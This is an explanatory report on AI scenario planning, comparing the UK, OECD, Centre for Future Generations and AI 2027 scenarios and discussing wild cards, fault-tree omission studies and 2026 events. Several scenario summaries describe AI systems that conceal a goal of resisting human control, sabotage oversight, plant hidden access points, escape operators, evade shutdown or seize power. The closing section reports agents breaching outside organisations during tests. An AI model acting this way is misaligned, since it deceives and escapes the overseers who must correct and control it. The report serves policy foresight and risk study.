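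Planners can keep a log of each deletion, the reason for it and what would change their minds. The log can be short because they delete pairs and triplets rather than whole futures. The Centre for Future Generations could record the exclusions in the table above in four lines. In one entry, the team might write that it ruled out a race without automated AI research because governments would not yet see AI as a security priority, and that it would reconsider if Washington and Beijing each committed more than $10 billion to a national AI project. Reversing that exclusion would restore 42 combinations.

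Planners sometimes return to futures they left out. In its 2025 report, GO-Science stated that it had excluded benign futures and explained why. A year later, it published a set of scenarios that included a more favourable one, Augmented Growth. The office doesn't say that the earlier statement led to the change, but the omission would have been easier to miss if the report hadn't recorded it.

A log of exclusions is useful only if someone reviews it. The team that made the exclusions is poorly placed to do this because it still holds the beliefs that led to them. The think tank sensibly asked its experts to point out plausible futures it had missed, but they were commenting on drafts, and it is easier to find fault with a written scenario than to notice a missing one. Giving reviewers the list of exclusions before drafting begins would help.

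Planners can also test a few deleted combinations by trying to write a path to each one from the present. *Polyscene* describes software that automates this. It accepts a combination only if it can find a plan that reaches it within a set budget and every situation along the way is also consistent. This test can reject a future that looks coherent in 2030 but that nobody could reach by then. It could also rescue a deleted combination that looked absurd only because nobody had thought about how it might come about. Ross and Ross take another approach. They disturb the scores with temporary shocks and see what happens to the consistent scenarios. For example, a planner could assume that a major AI accident cancels the usual pressures for two years.

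Logging decisions is much harder at the later stages, where planners group combinations or vote on them. The Centre for Future Generations went from 210 combinations to ten narratives by discussion, and a full record would need a reason for every merger. A practical compromise is to record, for each finished scenario, which driver states could change without making it a different story. Someone testing a policy could then vary those states and see whether the policy still worked. When making the final choice, planners can also measure how much the remaining candidates differ, which helps them avoid picking several versions of the same future.

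A log can include only combinations that were on the grid. The think tank's nine questions left out war, for example, and reviewers had to distinguish futures with a war from futures without one.

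## What published AI scenarios describe

Several groups have published scenarios for advanced AI, and they usually call all of them plausible. This places the scenarios inside the futures cone but doesn't show which are near its centre. Readers have to judge that from each scenario's content and from how likely its writers thought it was.

### The UK's five futures for 2030

Among the Government Office for Science's June 2026 scenarios, AI progress slows in Slow Burn and Open Frontier, continues in Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy, and speeds up sharply in Take-Off.

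In Slow Burn, progress slows after 2028 because computing power and good data run short and current designs reach their limits. AI systems write nearly all code and do well-defined jobs as well as a competent human assistant, but people still have to step in occasionally. A fall in the AI market in 2028 wipes out many start-ups, though Britain avoids a recession. Job losses fall mainly on junior staff. Developers turn from research to selling cheap products, which suits China because of its factories and energy supply.

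Open Frontier has AI of about the same ability but is much more dangerous, which suggests that slower progress would not by itself make AI safe. Conflict in East Asia cuts the supply of chips, so businesses choose open-weight models, which need less computing power and are nearly as good as the best closed ones. These models make AI cheap and leave Britain less dependent on the United States. They also let criminals and hostile states automate hacking campaigns that last for weeks, and a few AI systems escape their operators, gather resources and evade shutdown.

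Augmented Growth and Transformation Economy also have equally capable AI, which can do most of what a remote worker does, including projects that would take a person a month or more. In Augmented Growth, Britain's allies have agreed on safety standards because of earlier accidents, although nobody can confirm that every country complies. The economy could grow by as much as a third over the 2030s, or about 2.9% a year. In Transformation Economy, two American companies own the leading systems. Unemployment reaches recession levels, people spend less and much of the profit leaves the country, so British growth suffers even though productivity has risen.

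In Take-Off, training gave the leading system a goal of resisting human control, and its developers didn't notice. It conceals this goal, sabotages work that would limit its autonomy and already has significant control over critical systems. A partnership between the US government and American companies controls access to the most advanced AI. Close allies, including Britain, get limited access several months later, and the public waits several months more.

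The table gives the score from 1 to 5 for each driver.

| Scenario | Capability | Access | Security | Adoption | Job displacement | Global cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow Burn | 1 | 3 | 4 | 1 | 1 | 3 |
| Open Frontier | 1 | 5 | 2 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Augmented Growth | 3 | 3 | 5 | 4 | 2 | 5 |
| Transformation Economy | 3 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 1 |
| Take-Off | 5 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 |

(An appendix gives Slow Burn a 2 for access, where the main text gives it a 3.)

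The Government Office for Science considers all five scenarios plausible and doesn't rank them. It does describe the middle level of capability as a continuation of current trends, which is close to what Voros calls the projected future. Judging by the office's own figures, AI could reach that level sooner in software. The office cites METR's estimate that the length of software tasks AI can complete about half the time grew from about 4 minutes in March 2024 to 12 hours in February 2026, which is one doubling about every three months. It also cites a rate of one doubling every seven months. A month of full-time work is about 160 hours, less than four doublings beyond 12 hours. AI would reach tasks of that length by early 2027 at the faster rate and by spring 2028 at the slower one, but in Transformation Economy it takes until 2029.

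The office warns against extrapolating from any single benchmark. Completing half of a set of software tasks is also much easier than doing most of a remote worker's job reliably. But someone who expects progress in software to carry over to other office work has reason to regard the middle scenarios as slower than the projected future. When the Department of Health and Social Care adapted the scenarios for its own planning, it assumed high capability and left out the two slow ones. It chose the other three for their relevance to health policy, so the omission doesn't show that it thought slow progress unlikely.

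### What changed from the 2023 set

Four of the five scenarios descend from the set that GO-Science made in 2023.

| 2023 scenario | Closest 2026 scenario | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| AI Disappoints | Slow Burn | Use of AI falls from 2 to 1, and access becomes more open |
| AI "Wild West" | Open Frontier | Capability falls from 3 to 1, and open models bring more benefits |
| AI Disrupts the Workforce | Transformation Economy | Use of AI rises from 3 to 5 |
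| Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge | Take-Off | Safety falls from 4 to 1 |
| Unpredictable Advanced AI | Merged into Take-Off | Augmented Growth takes its place in the set |

The office scores each scenario's capability relative to the AI available at the time, so a lower score in 2026 doesn't mean weaker AI. AI Disrupts the Workforce scored 4 with "capable narrow AI systems", while its 2026 successor scores 3 with systems that match an average person at most cognitive tasks.

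The change in Take-Off's safety score from 4 to 1 is a more serious correction. The 2023 version gave the scenario a 4 even though a system in it might have become so capable that nobody could evaluate it across all its uses. The Government Office for Science says the new score reflects the scenario's themes more accurately.

The office has also come to see lasting disappointment with AI as less likely, which moves that outcome away from the centre of the cone. One of its 2023 scenarios described AI that improved more slowly than many expected and left investors looking for the next big thing. Less than three years later, the office thinks AI is unlikely to disappoint conclusively, even if progress slows, because companies would keep finding new uses for the systems they already had.

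### The OECD's four speeds

Hobbs, Docherty and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring possible AI trajectories through 2030*, describe four paths on which AI progress stalls, slows, continues or accelerates. They wrote the working paper for the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, but the views are their own. According to a summary in the OECD's *Venture capital investments in artificial intelligence through 2025*, all four paths are plausible and draw on expert opinion and a trial version of the OECD's AI capability indicators. The paper offers the paths as a baseline that others can use to work out the effects on jobs, security or anything else.

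The stalled path is the most useful addition to the five UK scenarios. AI keeps improving in all five, so a department that used only those would never consider what happens if it stops. Suppose a hospital signs a ten-year contract for an AI system that makes too many errors now but should be reliable by 2029. The contract might look sensible in all five scenarios but be a bad one if progress stalls.

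A scenario that describes only accelerated progress is less useful to a planner, because it can't show whether society would cope with the resulting capabilities. In Take-Off, the danger comes from fast progress combined with an arms race and a system that conceals its goals.

### Five stories with ten endings

The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* contains five dated stories that begin in mid-2025 and mostly end between 2028 and 2032. Governments, including European ones, act throughout. The leading American developer in the stories, FrontierAI, is fictional.

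| Scenario | What both endings share | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good training data runs out, AI agents struggle with long tasks and funding dries up | A bright winter: FrontierAI's last giant training run brings modest gains, and cheap, useful AI spreads | Decentralised mayhem: the run succeeds, a rival releases a similar open model, and hackers use versions without safeguards |
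| Big AI | A few American companies dominate, and Washington moves against open models | The agent economy: a European company becomes competitive and gives customers a choice | Silicon blackmail: Europe has no good alternative when American companies suspend their services |
| Diplomacy | An AI agent called Nova copies itself out of its developer's control, and governments begin to cooperate | Licensed utopia: researchers learn to detect deception in AI, and a treaty licenses advanced systems | Unstable pause: AI reasoning becomes unreadable, and the United States and China start to loosen their pause |
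| Arms Race | Both countries run state-backed AI projects, and China steals American models | Hot War: China invades Taiwan, and automated weapons escalate the fighting | Multipolar World: China blockades Taiwan, and a nuclear stand-off ends in a fragile truce |
| Take-off | AI takes over nearly all AI research by mid-2028 and runs whole organisations by 2030 | The cognitive revolution: AI brings abundance, but people no longer steer society | Loss of control: AI systems that had only seemed loyal seize power in 2032 |

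In most of the stories, people could see which ending was coming. The Plateau endings diverge when FrontierAI's training run fails or succeeds, and the Arms Race endings diverge when Chinese ships either land troops or stop short of the coast. A government could prepare a response to each ending and wait. In Take-off, however, the two endings share the same history until early 2030, and the AI looks equally helpful in both. Some FrontierAI researchers suspect in 2027 that their models are only pretending to cooperate. They are right in one ending and largely wrong in the other, but they can't measure anything at the time that would tell them which. Waiting for proof would therefore be a poor plan in Take-off, though it might work well in Plateau.

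The Centre for Future Generations describes all its scenarios as plausible trajectories. Under Voros's stricter definitions, a few of the endings would sit further out in the cone. Licensed utopia depends on researchers discovering how to tell whether an AI system is being deceptive, and then how to stop it from scheming. Nobody knows how to do either reliably, so this ending is possible in Voros's sense rather than plausible. Loss of control has an epilogue that runs to 2196, by which time an AI has colonised hundreds of star systems and only 220 million people are left on Earth. That too requires knowledge nobody has yet.

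Plateau has matched events least well so far. It describes general-purpose agents that still struggle with long tasks in 2026, and progress that has levelled off further by the end of that year. METR's figure of 12 hours for February 2026 is hard to reconcile with this, although it covers only software. A planner choosing a slow scenario today would do better to start with Slow Burn, where the slowdown comes after 2028.

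### One path in detail

Some writers describe a single path in as much detail as they can. In August 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, who later led the AI Futures Project, posted *What 2026 Looks Like* on the forum LessWrong. It covers each year from 2022 to 2026, and he tried to make it as realistic as he could. The project credits it with anticipating popular chatbots, American controls on chip exports and training runs costing $100 million, all more than a year before ChatGPT. It was less accurate about Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation. Kokotajlo expected AI to play as well as human experts in 2025, but Meta's Cicero was already outscoring most human players in 2022. He also expected propaganda and censorship to divide the internet much more than they have.

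AI 2027, the project's scenario of April 2025, follows a fictional American company called OpenBrain that uses AI to speed up its own research. China steals one of its models early in 2027. By March the company has AI that outperforms the best human programmers, and in autumn its staff find evidence that its newest system is working against them. A committee must decide whether to slow down. In one ending the company does not slow down, and AI kills almost everyone in 2030. In the other the company switches to systems that people can understand better. Humanity survives, but a very small group controls the most powerful technology in history.

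Both works describe roughly what their writers expected, so they fit the "predicted" class that Voros tried and dropped better than the scenario sets' "plausible" class. AI 2027's writers said that their median date for artificial general intelligence was somewhat later than the story's, and that 2027 was more like their single most likely year. The most likely year can be earlier than the median. Suppose a forecaster gives 2026 a 5% chance, 2027 20%, 2028 17%, 2029 12% and all later dates together 46%. The most likely year is 2027, but there is a 75% chance that the event comes later, and the median falls in 2029.

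*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (February 2026), the project's review of the story's first year, found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the story's pace, while most of the predictions without numbers were on schedule. The first result is more informative because the people who wrote the vaguer predictions also decided whether they had come true. In the story, AI overtakes the best programmers 23 months after publication. At 65% of that pace, it would take about 35 months, moving the date from March 2027 to about March 2028. But progress in 2025 may be a poor guide to later years. By April 2026, Kokotajlo and his colleagues had brought their forecasts forward again, partly because the length of tasks AI could complete was growing faster than they had assumed.

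#### Why write only one

A detailed path makes writers explain how each event leads to the next. Kokotajlo said he wrote his story partly because trying to describe a concrete example can reveal that an idea is more or less plausible than it seemed. The Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, for example, explains how an AI system called Nova escaped. Nova planted hidden access points in its developer's systems while helping engineers improve their security. The company later ran Nova on less secure computers belonging to other firms. A user then pressed it to make fast profits, and Nova used one of the access points to copy itself to rented servers. A security officer can check whether a real company has any of these weaknesses.

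The detail also gives critics specific claims to examine. Each conversation with Nova starts a fresh copy with no memory of earlier ones, yet the copy that escapes finds an access point that another copy had planted months before. The story's only explanation is that Nova "rediscovered" it. The copy may have searched the system, or the access point may have followed a pattern that any copy would recognise. The story would need to specify which, because a company could prevent the first by limiting what each copy can search, but might have to replace code that earlier copies had written to prevent the second.

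The main danger is that readers take the story for a forecast. In January 2026 the *Guardian* treated AI 2027 as a schedule, reporting that a leading AI expert had delayed his timeline for AI's possible destruction of humanity. This misreading is partly the project's own doing, since it put a year in the title and published forecasts alongside the story. A detailed path is also very unlikely to happen exactly as written, because every added event lowers its probability. If 2027 ends without a company like the story's fictional OpenBrain, some readers will probably dismiss the whole warning, including the parts that never depended on the date.

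J. D. Vance, the US vice-president, said in May 2025 that he had read AI 2027. A government that planned around that scenario would be poorly prepared if AI spread slowly, or if the leading developer turned out to be Chinese. News Ghana's *IMF Warns Governments Not to Lock Policy on Single AI Outlook* reports that Bo Li, a deputy managing director of the International Monetary Fund, warned finance officials in April 2026 against locking policy into one view of how capable AI will be or how fast it will spread. The fund had worked with the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and others on two broad scenarios, one with gradual, uneven adoption and one with faster, wider adoption. Li said the two could affect jobs, interest rates and public spending very differently.

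A single path is therefore useful for finding flaws in an argument, but it is a poor basis for a budget. A team could write one in detail, ask critics to attack it, and use what it learned to improve a set of scenarios. AI 2027 has two endings, but both depend on the same extremely fast progress up to the autumn of 2027, so a plan that works in both may still fail if that progress takes ten years longer.

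### Futures that people want

*AI 2040: Plan A* (July 2026) describes itself as a recommendation, not a prediction, so by its own standards it belongs in the preferable class of the cone. Checking it against events, as the AI Futures Project did with AI 2027, would be the wrong test. If governments ignore the plan and things go badly, that doesn't show the plan was wrong. A better test is whether its steps are feasible and the future it aims for is good.

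The Foresight Institute, a non-profit that promotes emerging technologies, describes two possible futures for 2035 in *AI Pathways* (2025). In one, people rely on AI tools they can control and choose not to build fully general, autonomous systems. In the other, development is spread among many groups that focus on defensive technology, such as protection against cyberattacks and pandemics. Readers might prefer the first if they fear a rogue AI, or the second if they fear a powerful government.

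People can also disagree about whether an ending is good. The Centre for Future Generations presents the cognitive revolution as the better of the two endings of Take-off, and it is better than the other, a machine takeover. In this ending, people are healthier and richer than ever, but they can no longer shape the future or fully understand it. AI systems consult them regularly but sometimes use resources on mathematical problems at people's expense. A voter who cares about self-government could decide this future isn't preferable.

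Good futures may also be harder to picture than bad ones. GO-Science commissioned a small study of public views on its 2023 scenarios. Participants found the risks easier to imagine than the opportunities, and they ranked safety above capability. Officials who write preferred futures without asking the public may describe breakthroughs that matter less to people than safety.

#### Working backwards

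Planners can turn a preferred future into a plan by backcasting, which means starting from that future and asking what would have to happen just before it, then before that, back to the present. The Canadian researcher John Robinson introduced the term in 1982 for work on energy policy. The Government Office for Science recommends backcasting for AI, and adds that planners should separate the steps Britain controls from those it can only influence.

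Suppose that, late in 2026, British officials want a version of Augmented Growth in which countries can check each other's compliance with safety standards. They might work backwards from that outcome.

| By the end of | What has to be true | Who decides |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | Inspectors can confirm whether the main AI countries follow the shared standards | All the countries that signed |
| 2029 | Inspectors have worked in American and Chinese data centres for a year | The United States and China |
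| 2028 | Governments have agreed what inspectors may see | All the countries that signed |
| 2027 | Engineers have tested tamper-proof monitoring equipment in a working data centre | Britain, if it pays for the test |

Britain controls only the last row, which comes first in time. The table shows that waiting for a treaty before running the test would delay everything else. Officials who planned forwards from this year's budget might make that mistake, because no treaty exists yet. The table also makes the date easier to challenge. If engineers say the test would take until the end of 2029, the whole schedule slips by two years, and officials must accept 2032 or find a quicker method.

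Backcasting has a weakness that Kokotajlo identified in fiction. He pointed out that most stories are written backwards, with events arranged to reach an ending the author already knows, but reality doesn't work that way. Officials who want inspections by 2030 will be tempted to assume that Washington and Beijing agree in time. A second team that hasn't seen the plan could guard against this by starting from the present and describing what each government would probably do next. If none of the paths it describes leads to inspections, the officials have found the step that needs most of their effort.

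### How the works compare

These works often agree. For example, the British and Brussels sets both include a fast scenario with an arms race and AI systems that hide their goals. This agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because some of the same people helped with several of the works. Hamish Hobbs, the first author of the OECD paper, advised the Government Office for Science and contributed to the Centre for Future Generations' scenarios. Kokotajlo and his colleague Eli Lifland also advised the think tank. None of them necessarily endorses the results, but a possibility that these people overlooked could easily be missing from every set.

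The table compares the sets and the single paths. It leaves out the preferred futures because they are meant to recommend a direction, not to cover a range of speeds.

| Work | Horizon | Number of futures | Slowest case | Fastest case | Government action | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Government Office for Science, 2026 set | 2030, with an outlook to 2040 | Five | Progress slows after 2028 | AI outperforms experts from 2029 | Other governments act, but the UK government does not | None |
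| Hobbs and colleagues | 2030 | Four | Progress stalls | Progress accelerates | Left for later analysis, since the paths describe AI progress | None, though all four count as plausible |
| Centre for Future Generations | Mostly 2028 to 2032 | Five, with ten endings | Progress levels off by late 2026 | AI does nearly all AI research by mid-2028 | Yes | None |
| *What 2026 Looks Like* | 2026 | One | One pace only | One pace only | Yes | None for the story as a whole |
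| AI 2027 | Main story to late 2027, with endings to about 2030 | One, with two endings | The company slows down in late 2027 | AI outperforms the best programmers by March 2027, and the company races on | Yes | In separate forecasts of when AI reaches key milestones |

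## Low-probability and unimagined outcomes

Some futures may be missing from every published AI scenario set because the writers thought them too unlikely or never imagined them. Planners call such futures wild cards, black swans or worst cases, often using the terms interchangeably.

### Wild cards, black swans and worst cases

A wild card is an event that people consider improbable but that would have a very large effect. *Wild Cards* (2001), an article adapted from the futurist John Petersen's book *Out of the Blue*, adds that wild cards affect the whole world, develop quickly and can't be controlled by any single institution. They can be good, like the discovery of cheap, clean and unlimited energy. Petersen doesn't count the movement of large numbers of women into paid jobs in the 1950s as a wild card, because it was gradual enough for society to adjust. By the same reasoning, a jump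 within days from today's AI systems to ones that outperform every human expert would be a wild card, but AI that improves a little every month would not, even if it eventually transformed the economy.

The essayist Nassim Nicholas Taleb, in his *Prologue to The Black Swan*, defines a black swan as an event that nothing in the past convincingly points to, that has an extreme impact, and that people afterwards explain in ways that make it look predictable. A planner can therefore list wild cards in advance but can usually recognise a black swan only in hindsight. Numerical definitions of black swans have given odd results. *Quantitative scenarios for cascading risks*, a Stanford paper on catastrophes that amplify each other, mentions one statistical definition that might exclude COVID-19 but include Lionel Messi's goal-scoring.

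A worst case is the most harmful of the outcomes under consideration, however likely it is. In one ending of AI 2027, AI kills almost everyone. Someone who gives that outcome a 1% chance could call it both a worst case and a wild card, but at 60% it would still be a worst case and too likely to be a wild card.

Taylor kept wild cards outside his cone, but Voros says any future outside the probable range could count as one. Some wild cards are plausible, some are possible, some are preposterous, and some have not been imagined yet. The table shows how an official in late 2026 might sort some AI examples.

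| Class | AI wild card | Reason for the class |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | A cyberattack closes a cloud company's data centres for a month, and hospitals in many countries lose AI systems they depend on | It needs no new knowledge |
| Possible | A new training method cuts the computing power needed for the strongest AI a thousandfold | Nobody knows such a method, but someone might find one |
| Preposterous | AI systems from rival companies all stop work one morning and demand legal rights | The official's colleagues would laugh |
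| Not yet imagined | Nobody can give an example | Describing it would move it into the cone |

Wild cards can also be preferable. Someone who worries about a few companies controlling AI might welcome the new training method. But a wild card can't be in the probable or projected classes, because it is improbable by definition.

### The case for covering them

The argument for planning around unlikely outcomes has four premises:

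- planners should weigh how much harm an outcome would do as well as how likely it is
- some outcomes of advanced AI would do far more harm than the likely ones
- there are many such outcomes, so their small chances add up
- preparation can reduce the harm

Suppose a government estimates a 60% chance that introducing AI in its benefits offices will lose it £500 million, and a 1% chance that an AI-assisted attack on the power grid will cost £100 billion. Multiplying each loss by its probability gives an expected loss of £300 million for the benefits offices and £1 billion for the grid, so the unlikely attack matters more. But if the chance of an attack is below 0.3%, the benefits offices have the larger expected loss. Nobody can reliably tell a 0.1% chance from a 1% chance for something that has never happened, so the case for prioritising an unlikely outcome is strongest when its expected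 loss remains the larger one across the whole range of disputed probabilities.

A large expected loss doesn't justify every precaution. A £200 million plan that would prevent only a tenth of the damage to the grid would save an average of £100 million (a 1% chance of saving £10 billion), so it wouldn't be worth its cost.

Planners can easily neglect extreme outcomes without meaning to. Kwakkel, Auping and van den End (2026), in *Identifying scenarios of interest under deep uncertainty*, describe how this happens in central banks. Futures close to the baseline seem the obvious ones to examine, while unprecedented events don't appear in the data economists use to build their models. Kwakkel and his colleagues warn that ignoring a high-impact scenario can lead to serious policy mistakes, even if the scenario seems very unlikely.

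#### How small chances add up

If ten independent events each have a 2% chance of happening by 2030, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. A planner who dismisses each event as too unlikely would be ignoring that combined risk.

AI risks, like the drivers of AI development, are rarely independent. Suppose a sudden jump in AI capability has a 5% chance. If it happens, each of ten risk events has a 21% chance, and otherwise each has a 1% chance. The overall chance of each event is still 2%, but the chance of several happening together is higher than if they were independent.

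| How the ten events are related | Chance of at least one | Chance of three or more |
|---|---|---|
| No two can happen together | 20% | 0% |
| They are independent | 18% | 0.1% |
| A jump in capability makes all of them likelier | 14% | 1.8% |
| They all happen or none does | 2% | 2% |

The expected number of events is 0.2 in every row. A shared cause raises both the chance that no events happen and the chance that several happen together. In this example, three or more events happen together about 20 times as often as they would if the events were independent.

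Several disasters together can do more harm than the sum of their separate harms. *Wild Cards* explains that one event can set off another, and that even unrelated events do more damage when they strike close together because the first has already strained the institutions that must respond. The Stanford paper tries to model this by projecting 19 indicators, including trade and economic growth, to 2075 under five catastrophes, one of which is runaway AI. In the model, the world recovers within 25 years of any single catastrophe, but not after several in quick succession. If the catastrophes modestly amplify each other, three to five together put humanity on a path to extinction. But the size of this effect is assumed, so the model can't establish that real disasters would amplify each other this much, and the paper notes that its results rest on many assumptions.

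### What people miss when a branch is missing

Planners who present a short list of dangers may rely on readers to remember that it is incomplete. In *Fault Trees*, Fischhoff, Slovic and Lichtenstein (1978) tested how well people do this. They used a fault tree, a diagram that sorts the things that could go wrong into branches, to show why a car might fail to start.

*Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes an experiment in which one group of 93 people saw a tree of reasons a car might fail to start. It had six main branches (battery, starting system, fuel system, ignition system, engine and mischief) and a seventh category for all other problems. Two smaller groups of students saw trees with three of the six branches missing. Everyone was told that the named branches probably didn't cover every possibility. Participants then imagined 100 delays caused by a car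 failing to start and estimated how many came from each category.

People who saw the full tree put 7.8% of the delays under "all other problems". People who saw a shortened tree should have added the missing branches' share to that category. Professional mechanics with an average of about 15 years' experience also did the task, 13 with the full tree and 16 with a shortened one. The last column of the table shows what each group would have answered if it had fully allowed for the missing branches, judging by the answers of people who saw the full tree.

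| Group | Missing branches | Share given to "all other problems" | Share if they had allowed for what was missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29 students | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 14.0% | 46.8% |
| 26 students | Battery, fuel, engine | 22.7% | 61.1% |
| 16 mechanics | Starting system, ignition, mischief | 21.5% | 44.1% |

Most of the missing share went to the branches that people could still see. The first group of students, for example, blamed the battery for 43% of delays, compared with 26% among people who saw the full tree. Expertise seems to have helped somewhat. In Slovic and colleagues' data, mechanics moved about 41% of the missing share to "all other problems", while students who saw the same shortened tree moved only about 16%. The size of this difference is uncertain because there were so few mechanics, and Slovic and colleagues describe them as almost as insensitive to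 the omissions as ordinary people.

In a second study, people who saw a shortened tree also gave a lower estimate of the overall chance that a car would fail to start. If the same happens with AI, an official who sees a diagram of three dangers will underestimate both the dangers it omits and the total danger.

The comparison with AI isn't exact. The researchers compared groups with each other rather than with real breakdown records, and the causes of car trouble are well known. Nobody has a full tree for AI, so experts could find it even harder to notice what is missing. Russo and Kolzow (1994), in *Where Is the Fault in Fault-Trees*, tested three possible explanations for this mistake. Missing causes may not come to mind, people may be unsure which branch a cause belongs to, or they may trust whoever drew the tree to have included everything important. If trust is part of the problem with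 AI scenarios, a set from a respected government office could mislead people more than a rough list from a colleague.

### Two objections

Planners can group wild cards by their effects, because the list of possible causes would never end. A health ministry could lose access to American AI models because of sanctions, a bankruptcy, a court order or a damaged undersea cable. It doesn't need a separate plan for each cause if the same plan would keep hospitals open in all four cases. Grouping by effect works less well when the cause changes what the ministry has to do. If a company withdrew its model after discovering that it had been sabotaging customers' work, the ministry would also have to check everything the model had produced.

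Another objection is that invented dangers draw attention away from real ones, and there is evidence for this. Slovic and colleagues describe studies in which people judged accidents to be as deadly as diseases, although diseases killed about 15 times as many people. The newspapers they examined carried more than three times as many articles about deaths from accidents as about deaths from disease. Merely discussing an unlikely hazard can make it seem more dangerous, whatever the evidence shows. Leading scientists in recombinant DNA research, which combines genes from different organisms, soon regretted raising its remote risks in public, because people in the debate came to treat hypothetical dangers as real.

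A workshop on AI wild cards could leave officials more worried about a strike by AI systems than about software that wrongly refuses thousands of benefit claims. Expected-loss calculations can make this worse, because someone can always imagine a loss large enough to dominate the calculation, however small its probability. Planners can limit this effect by deciding in advance how much time to spend on wild cards, and by writing down how likely they think each one is before anyone tells a vivid story about it.

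People tend to overestimate vivid dangers they have heard about and underestimate those nobody mentions, so leaving wild cards out would not give planners a balanced view of risk. A ministry might reasonably spend a tenth of its planning time on wild cards and the rest on more likely problems, but spending none on them would be harder to justify.

### Four techniques

#### Shocks laid over each scenario

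Planners can take a finished scenario set and ask how a sudden event would play out in each scenario. *Playing the Wild Card* describes this as a way to understand the original scenarios better, not to replace them. *The Four GEO Scenarios* (2026), from the University of Oxford's Blavatnik School of Government, presents four scenarios for the global economic order in 2040 and applies four shocks to each: a cryptocurrency crash, a pandemic, a heatwave and unrest that disrupts the Panama Canal. In the scenario where the United States has given up economic leadership, it still sends troops to take over the canal. China stays out in return for fewer American naval deployments in the South China Sea.

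The same shock can have very different effects in different scenarios. Suppose thieves publish the strongest AI model online, where anyone can download it. The table shows what might follow in three of the British scenarios for 2030.

| Scenario | Likely effect of the theft |
|---|---|
| Open Frontier | Little changes, because open-weight models are already nearly as good |
| Transformation Economy | Two American companies lose much of their power over prices, and both British firms and criminals get cheap AI |
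| Take-Off | A system that secretly resists human control can now run on thousands of computers that nobody monitors |

GO-Science recommends testing plans against "unanticipated shocks". The test works better if an outsider chooses the shock and keeps it secret until the session begins, because planners will already have anticipated any shock they choose themselves.

#### A full scenario for the tail

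An event that would change most drivers for years needs its own scenario, because a shock is too brief a treatment. Machines that outperform experts have one in Take-Off. The runaway AI scenario in the Stanford paper is much shorter, but in it, AI systems become unstoppable because certain social groups finance them and share their aims. Readers might then start to watch who funds AI, as well as what it can do.

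Kwakkel and colleagues use a computer to look for extreme scenarios. They set a range for each uncertain variable, sample many combinations from those ranges without treating any as more likely, and run each combination through an economic model. They then pick out the results that would worry policymakers and trace them back to the combinations that produced them. When they applied this method to financial stress in the euro area, they found scenarios that common methods could overlook. They also found that larger models with a better fit to past data tended to produce a narrower spread of outcomes, so the models that look most reliable may be less useful for finding extremes.

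No model of AI's effects on society has been tested nearly as well as the standard economic models, so computer-generated AI scenarios would deserve less trust than economic ones. Planners can still work backwards from a bad outcome without a computer, for example by asking what combination of events would leave every British hospital without AI for a month.

#### A published list of exclusions

The Oxford scenarios come with a list of seven tail risks that their writers left out, mostly because they judged them implausible:

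- China fully replacing the United States as the dominant global power
- the EU breaking up
- a global conflict
- the collapse of a major ecosystem
- a lethal global pandemic
- severe disruption of satellites
- the United States closing dollar markets

A list of excluded events, unlike a log of pruned combinations, can include events that were never on the planners' grid. It also lets readers estimate how much risk they accept by relying on the scenarios. If seven excluded events are independent and each has a 2% chance of happening by 2040, the chance of at least one is about 13%. At 5% each, it is about 30%.

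None of the seven events on the list is about AI, so an AI planner should check whether the scenario where technology shapes the future covers it or whether an AI disaster was never considered. An event excluded as the basis for a scenario can still appear elsewhere. A lethal pandemic is excluded in this way, but a pandemic that disrupts supply chains is one of the four shocks.

The fault-tree results suggest that a list like this is much better than a general warning that other things could happen, which the students and mechanics largely ignored. But a list of exclusions can also look complete when it isn't. Planners could add a line for events nobody has thought of and base its probability on how many recent surprises were missing from their earlier lists.

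#### Reserves that don't depend on the cause

An organisation can also keep spare money, staff or equipment that would be useful whatever went wrong. A hospital might train enough staff to run its wards for two weeks without AI. Suppose this costs £3 million and would save £40 million if the AI system failed. Suppose also that six independent events, each with a 2% chance, could cause that failure. No single event justifies the cost, because 2% of £40 million is £800,000. But the chance of at least one is about 11%, which makes the training worth about £4.6 million. Events that nobody listed could add to its value.

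A backup offers no protection against an event that destroys both it and the main system. Slovic and colleagues give the example of the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama, where one fire damaged all five emergency cooling systems because their electrical cables ran too close together. A hospital whose backup AI runs in the same data centre as its main system would have the same problem.

Protection can also encourage people to take more risk. Dams make floods rarer but encourage building on flood plains, and Slovic and colleagues cite research showing that average yearly flood losses in the United States grew as a result. A hospital with a good backup might similarly hand more of its work to AI. No reserve can help after an event that leaves nobody alive to use it, so planners have to prevent those outcomes.

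### Testing foresight on the events of 2026

During a test of their hacking skills in July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) found that about 700 of some 1,200 agents had taken part. At the end of July, Anthropic disclosed that its models had breached three organisations during misconfigured tests dating back to April, as Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests*.

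Both companies later paused some of their own training. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (September 2026) describes a two-week pause in part of its training, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) describes a pause of several weeks in some of its riskier training. In September, the Associated Press reported another pause in *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites...*

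Earlier scenarios had described AI systems gaining access to outside computers, but in different circumstances. In the Centre for Future Generations' Diplomacy scenario, the AI agent Nova escapes while working for a customer, and in Open Frontier a few AI systems escape their operators. Someone preparing for these scenarios would probably have monitored AI systems already in use, but the real breaches came from developers' tests. GO-Science's Advanced AI on a Knife's Edge describes a system that may be too capable to evaluate fully, which is a different problem from a test that harms an outside company.

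AI 2027 came closest to describing the real pauses. In one of its endings, a company slows down, though about a year later than the real pauses began. The Centre for Future Generations describes a pause by the United States and China, which governments would decide on rather than companies. GO-Science's report on its 2023 scenarios mentions a March 2023 open letter that called on AI developers to pause training for six months. The idea was familiar, but a company that relied on new models arriving on schedule would have found few details to help it prepare.

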